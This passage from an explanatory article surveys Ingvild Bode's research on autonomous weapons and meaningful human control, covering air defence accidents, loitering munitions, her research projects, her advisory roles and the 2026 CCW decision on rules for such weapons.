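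Their main answer to the legal view is that states can reinterpret the law. During the 2010s, governments defending drone strikes offered competing interpretations of basic standards, such as when an attack is "imminent" and when a state is responsible for an armed group. Bode and Huelss concluded that states agreed much less about what these standards meant than they had ten years earlier. They expect autonomous weapons to add to the disagreement.

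This shows why legal coverage may restrain states less than it seems to, but it does not refute Jeutner, because a weapon can be fully subject to a rule whose meaning is in dispute. The evidence is strongest for the law on when states may use force, which was central to the drone dispute, and weaker for the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, which matter more in the Geneva talks. The drone case is also an imperfect example of silent norm-making, because governments openly defended many of their new interpretations of the law with legal arguments that other states could answer.

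If states can stretch old rules, they can try to stretch a new treaty too. A narrow prohibition would be harder to stretch than a broad term like "imminent", but only if states could agree on what it prohibited. Bode still hopes for binding law, but she told Ruigrok that defence ministries would still have to implement it through military doctrine and training, alongside standards set by industry.

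## The AutoNorms project and current roles

### Countries, settings and team

In the AutoNorms project, Bode studied how weapons that use AI change international norms on the use of force, and looked for silent norm-making in particular countries and weapons. The project ran from August 2020 to July 2025 on a European Research Council grant of €1,499,759.

In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* (2020), Bode chose to study China, Japan, Russia and the United States because they had invested most in military AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries. At the time, the United States was the most open about its plans. Russian diplomats questioned whether autonomous weapons existed, although Russian firms were reportedly developing them. China seemed willing to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons but defined them in an unusual way. Japan preferred to wait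 and see.

Bode planned to follow practices in four settings within these countries. The first was the military, where the wish for speed and efficiency can conflict with older ideas of courage and honour. The second was diplomacy, mainly the CCW talks. The third was civilian technology that armed forces might adapt, such as self-driving cars. The fourth was popular culture, because films and news images influence what people expect of robots.

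Huelss worked on the project throughout. Anna Nadibaidze studied Russia and Guangyu Qiao-Franco studied China. Tom Watts, a specialist in American foreign policy, was an associate researcher from September 2020 to September 2022, according to his submission to a parliamentary inquiry in London, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

The team concluded that Russia's position in Geneva owed much to its pursuit of status, and that American arguments drew on stories about AI from popular culture, including *The Terminator*. These findings appear in *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a progress report published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, that covers the project up to January 2025. By then Bode had added France and India to the countries studied. Japan seems to have received less attention than she first intended. It features in a comparison of popular narratives about military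 AI, but the report's findings on diplomatic positions cover only China, Russia and the United States.

### Studying secretive militaries

Armed forces rarely let outsiders watch them test or operate new weapons, and the team could not observe exercises, least of all in Russia and China. Team members attended UN meetings as observers and talked informally with diplomats and experts. Bode told Ruigrok that this gradually earned them invitations to closed meetings held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

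They also read manufacturers' brochures, press releases and interviews. Where a military system was poorly documented, they looked at civilian products that used similar technology. Accidents were especially useful because they led to official inquiries and made people more willing to talk.

All these sources have weaknesses. Manufacturers want to sell their products, and readers cannot check what a diplomat said in private. A brochure may explain what a weapon can do, but it does not contain soldiers' orders for using it. Accidents reveal more about use, but they leave out the many occasions when air defence worked, an objection Highley raised to the 2022 book. They therefore cannot show what soldiers routinely do and consider proper.

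### Air defence and the ten-second decision

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven were short-range weapons that protect a ship or base, eleven defended a wider area, and six were for shooting down ballistic missiles. For each system, Bode and Watts recorded which tasks the software performed, how upgrades had changed them and, where they could, its reaction time and how many targets it could handle at once. They warned that the entries were indicative, since much of the technical information is secret.

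Most such systems have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires within preset limits unless the operator stops it. Engineers began to automate short-range systems in the 1970s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to react. Several of these weapons, including the French Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to attacking it.

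Bode and Watts then studied the five accidents that also appear in the 2022 book with Huelss. The example of an operator with ten seconds comes from Iran. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian crew was on duty with a Tor-M1, a Russian-made, vehicle-mounted missile launcher. Iranian air defences were on their highest alert, and the crew had heard several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

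An aircraft appeared on the crew's radar. They apparently lacked a full picture of the civilian traffic over Tehran. They tried to ask their superiors for permission to fire but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy traffic on the network. The aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor all suggested an airliner, but the crew had only about ten seconds to interpret the data. They fired two missiles and destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board.

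This case shows how little an operator can check in ten seconds, but it is weaker evidence that people rubber-stamp what a machine proposes. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the launcher was probably in manual mode, because its software was unlikely to have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. If so, the crew misidentified the plane themselves. Much of the detail also comes from the Revolutionary Guards, who operated the launcher and had reason to stress how difficult the crew's position was.

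The American Patriot system provides better evidence of misplaced trust. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew fired. They had about a minute to decide, far longer than the Iranians had, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. It had not properly warned operators that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Another minute would probably not have helped them much, because they had little reason to doubt what they saw. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F-18. The two incidents killed three airmen and were two of the system's 11 engagements in the invasion.

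Trusting an automated system too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending. Bode and Watts argue that the system's design contributed to the confusion, even though the case seems to support calls for more automation. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, without the captain's knowledge, and reassigned the old one to a Navy plane landing on a carrier.

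Bode and Watts derived three conditions for meaningful human control from these cases. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. They must also be able to call off an attack. Bode and Watts wanted states to write these conditions into a treaty.

### How reduced control comes to seem normal

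Bode's explanation begins with the decision to automate. Once software detects and tracks targets, the operator goes from actively controlling the system to supervising it, and may have nothing useful to do for hours and then must act within seconds. When an accident happens, officials tend to blame human error and improve the training or the displays, but leave the division of work between people and machines much the same. Other states buy similar systems and train crews to run them. After some decades, having a person at the console counts as human control, regardless of what that person can do.

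American law illustrates the last step. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal fire, but has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that in practice a "warm body" at the control station is enough.

In a lecture summarised in the Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms?* (2021), Bode argued that states in Geneva either ignored existing weapons or, less often, approved of them, and so accepted the reduced form of human control without examining it. Bode and Watts quote a British example from 2014, when Lord Astor of Hever answered a parliamentary question to the Ministry of Defence by saying that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations. He mentioned the Phalanx, an automated naval gun, as one of the few systems that found their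 own targets, but added that a human still had to authorise firing. He did not say how long that person had to decide or what they could check.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extended the argument to recent diplomacy. Many states have endorsed human control or oversight in non-binding declarations, but they have not settled how good that control must be. She argues that habits of use therefore set that standard.

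The armed forces' reactions do not entirely fit this account. The US Army called the Patriot's rate of friendly fire unacceptable, and new rules required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. After the *Vincennes* disaster, a seven-year research project led to new Aegis displays. The Army and Navy evidently thought something was wrong with the control they had. Bode and Watts answer that such changes were tactical, and that nobody seriously reconsidered whether to keep automating. This is fair, but "accepted" then describes the two services' view of the arrangement better than "appropriate" does.

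In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, raised the more basic objection that systems such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. They operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they attack munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. The objection is worth taking seriously because the Campaign had no wish to defend autonomous weapons, and Bode and Watts supported its call for new law.

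Bode and Watts reply that such limits can fail, as they did when air defences destroyed airliners, and that an override is of little use to someone who lacks the time or knowledge to use it. This is a strong reply to the claim that a human supervisor guarantees control, but it is weaker for a ship under missile attack at sea with no civilians nearby. The ship may sink without a six-second automatic response, and the decision to switch the system on at that place and time may be all the control anyone can have. Their three conditions, taken literally, would be very hard to meet in such a case.

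The Campaign's judgement also supports Bode's argument in one respect, because even opponents of autonomous weapons regarded the routine as proper. But they gave reasons, so their view may reflect a considered judgement about air defence rather than a habit they had absorbed.

### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge and can circle over an area, find a target and crash into it. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models, a few of which never entered service, and studied how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

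The earliest models were large and designed to attack radars. Since the early 2010s manufacturers have moved towards smaller ones that soldiers can carry, and 14 of the 24 can take a fragmentation warhead for attacks on people. Companies advertise several for fighting in cities, where situations that the software's designers did not foresee are more likely. All 24 can navigate at least partly on their own. Most manufacturers say that an operator must approve the target, and most models let the operator abort the attack. But at least eight apparently come with software for recognising targets.

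Bode and Watts concluded that many of these weapons may already be able to attack without human approval, but that one cannot tell from public sources whether anyone has used them this way. In 2021, for example, a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 against militias in 2020 without an operator's control. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator always carries out the mission, though before the report came out it had advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes.

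Either statement could have been marketing. Bode and Watts quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned that companies exaggerate the autonomy of weapons that often only steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. If he is right, the catalogue may make these weapons look more autonomous than they are. Bode and Watts accept this risk and recommend that governments publish more about how operators control the weapons and what training they receive.

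By early 2023, the two sides in Ukraine had together used at least six types of loitering munition. That January Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called attacks without a human in the loop a "logical and inevitable next step". His statement is stronger evidence of a changing norm than a brochure, because an official was saying what he thought acceptable. But Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian officer, said his side had not yet crossed the line into such attacks, which suggests the line still mattered.

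The study calls direct human control over targeting a widely accepted principle and urges states to strengthen it. The norm that a person should approve each attack had therefore survived, at least in public. Bode and Watts doubted the quality of that approval, because operators near the front have little time and may trust the software too readily. They based these concerns largely on their work on air defence, and had no inquiry into a loitering munition to draw on that was comparable to those on the Patriot or the *Vincennes*.

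They recommended a binding treaty that would forbid autonomous attacks on people and keep machine learning out of these weapons' targeting functions. The treaty would also limit how long and over how large an area the weapons could operate, and keep fully autonomous ones out of populated places. Bode and Watts (2023) repeated the call for binding rules on the ICRC's blog that June.

### AutoPractices and HuMach

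From June 2024 to December 2025, Bode led AutoPractices with a further European Research Council grant, intended for applying research. The project's premise was that practices can weaken human control and better ones might restore it. According to CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies*, the aim was a practical toolkit that would spread a stronger norm of human control from the bottom up, without waiting for governments to agree on one.

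The team included Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By July 2025 it had consulted 47 people, including soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, through a survey, interviews and two workshops. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) sets out the interim results and defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to decide in time what to do, and to act in a way that can change how the system is used.

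It groups the recommended practices under eight themes and ties many of them to a stage in a system's life, from before development to retirement. For example, buyers should identify a system's known limits before acquiring it, and users should report problems to developers. Designers should not reduce people's role to a veto or nominal approval.

Some of this advice would have helped the Patriot crews, who did not know about faults that their superiors knew about. It is less useful to a crew with ten seconds to decide, though a better link to air traffic data might have helped the Iranians. The participants were volunteers whom the team chose for their expertise, so their agreement does not show that defence ministries will adopt the practices or that the practices improve decisions in combat.

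Bode's 2023 grant from the Independent Research Fund Denmark funds the HuMach project, which runs from August 2025 to July 2028. It is about how people and machines interact in the military, and how much agency people still exercise when software does part of the work.

### Advisory roles

Bode is a fellow in the Security and Technology Programme of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She is also an academic ambassador for Lawful by Design, an initiative led by Article 36 Legal, a role she held by April 2026. In 2024, RUSI's journal published her article on AI and international relations, which CORDIS lists among the results of AutoNorms.

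In 2023 and 2024 she co-chaired a research group on AI and autonomy in defence systems at the standards association of the IEEE, an international organisation of engineers. The group produced the model of a system's life cycle that AutoPractices later used.

She was also an expert member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023, and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies served as its secretariat. Her 2025 paper on human control appeared in the commission's series of policy notes. UNIDIR still lists her membership as current, but Ruigrok referred to it in the past tense, so it had probably ended by April 2026.

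### Views in 2026 and the Geneva decision

In the April 2026 interview, Bode hoped for binding law but said armed forces and companies must change their practices with or without it. She objected to the idea that AI simply happens to people, because designers and policymakers choose what to build and how to use it.

She was not optimistic about the largest powers. She told Ruigrok that the United States had turned back towards deregulation and was pressuring companies that tried to limit the military use of their products. China had called for a ban so narrow that it left out much of what militaries already do. She was more curious about China's strict rules for civilian AI, which might also restrain military systems built on the same technology.

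Bode also fears that if people accept weak human control in war, they will accept it more easily in policing, welfare and employment. This is possible, but civilian practice may also influence military practice. Police forces and welfare offices have their own reasons to automate, such as saving money, and AutoNorms set out to study how civilian technology affects weapons.

On 21 November 2026, CCW states agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and states left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

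The decision falls short of the law Bode wants, but the text's wording may matter as much as its legal status. If the text requires only that a person approve each attack, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have complied with it, and the crew that shot down Flight 752 probably would have too. Rules based on the three conditions she set out with Watts would require much more, and governments that rely on automatic air defence would have good reason to oppose them.
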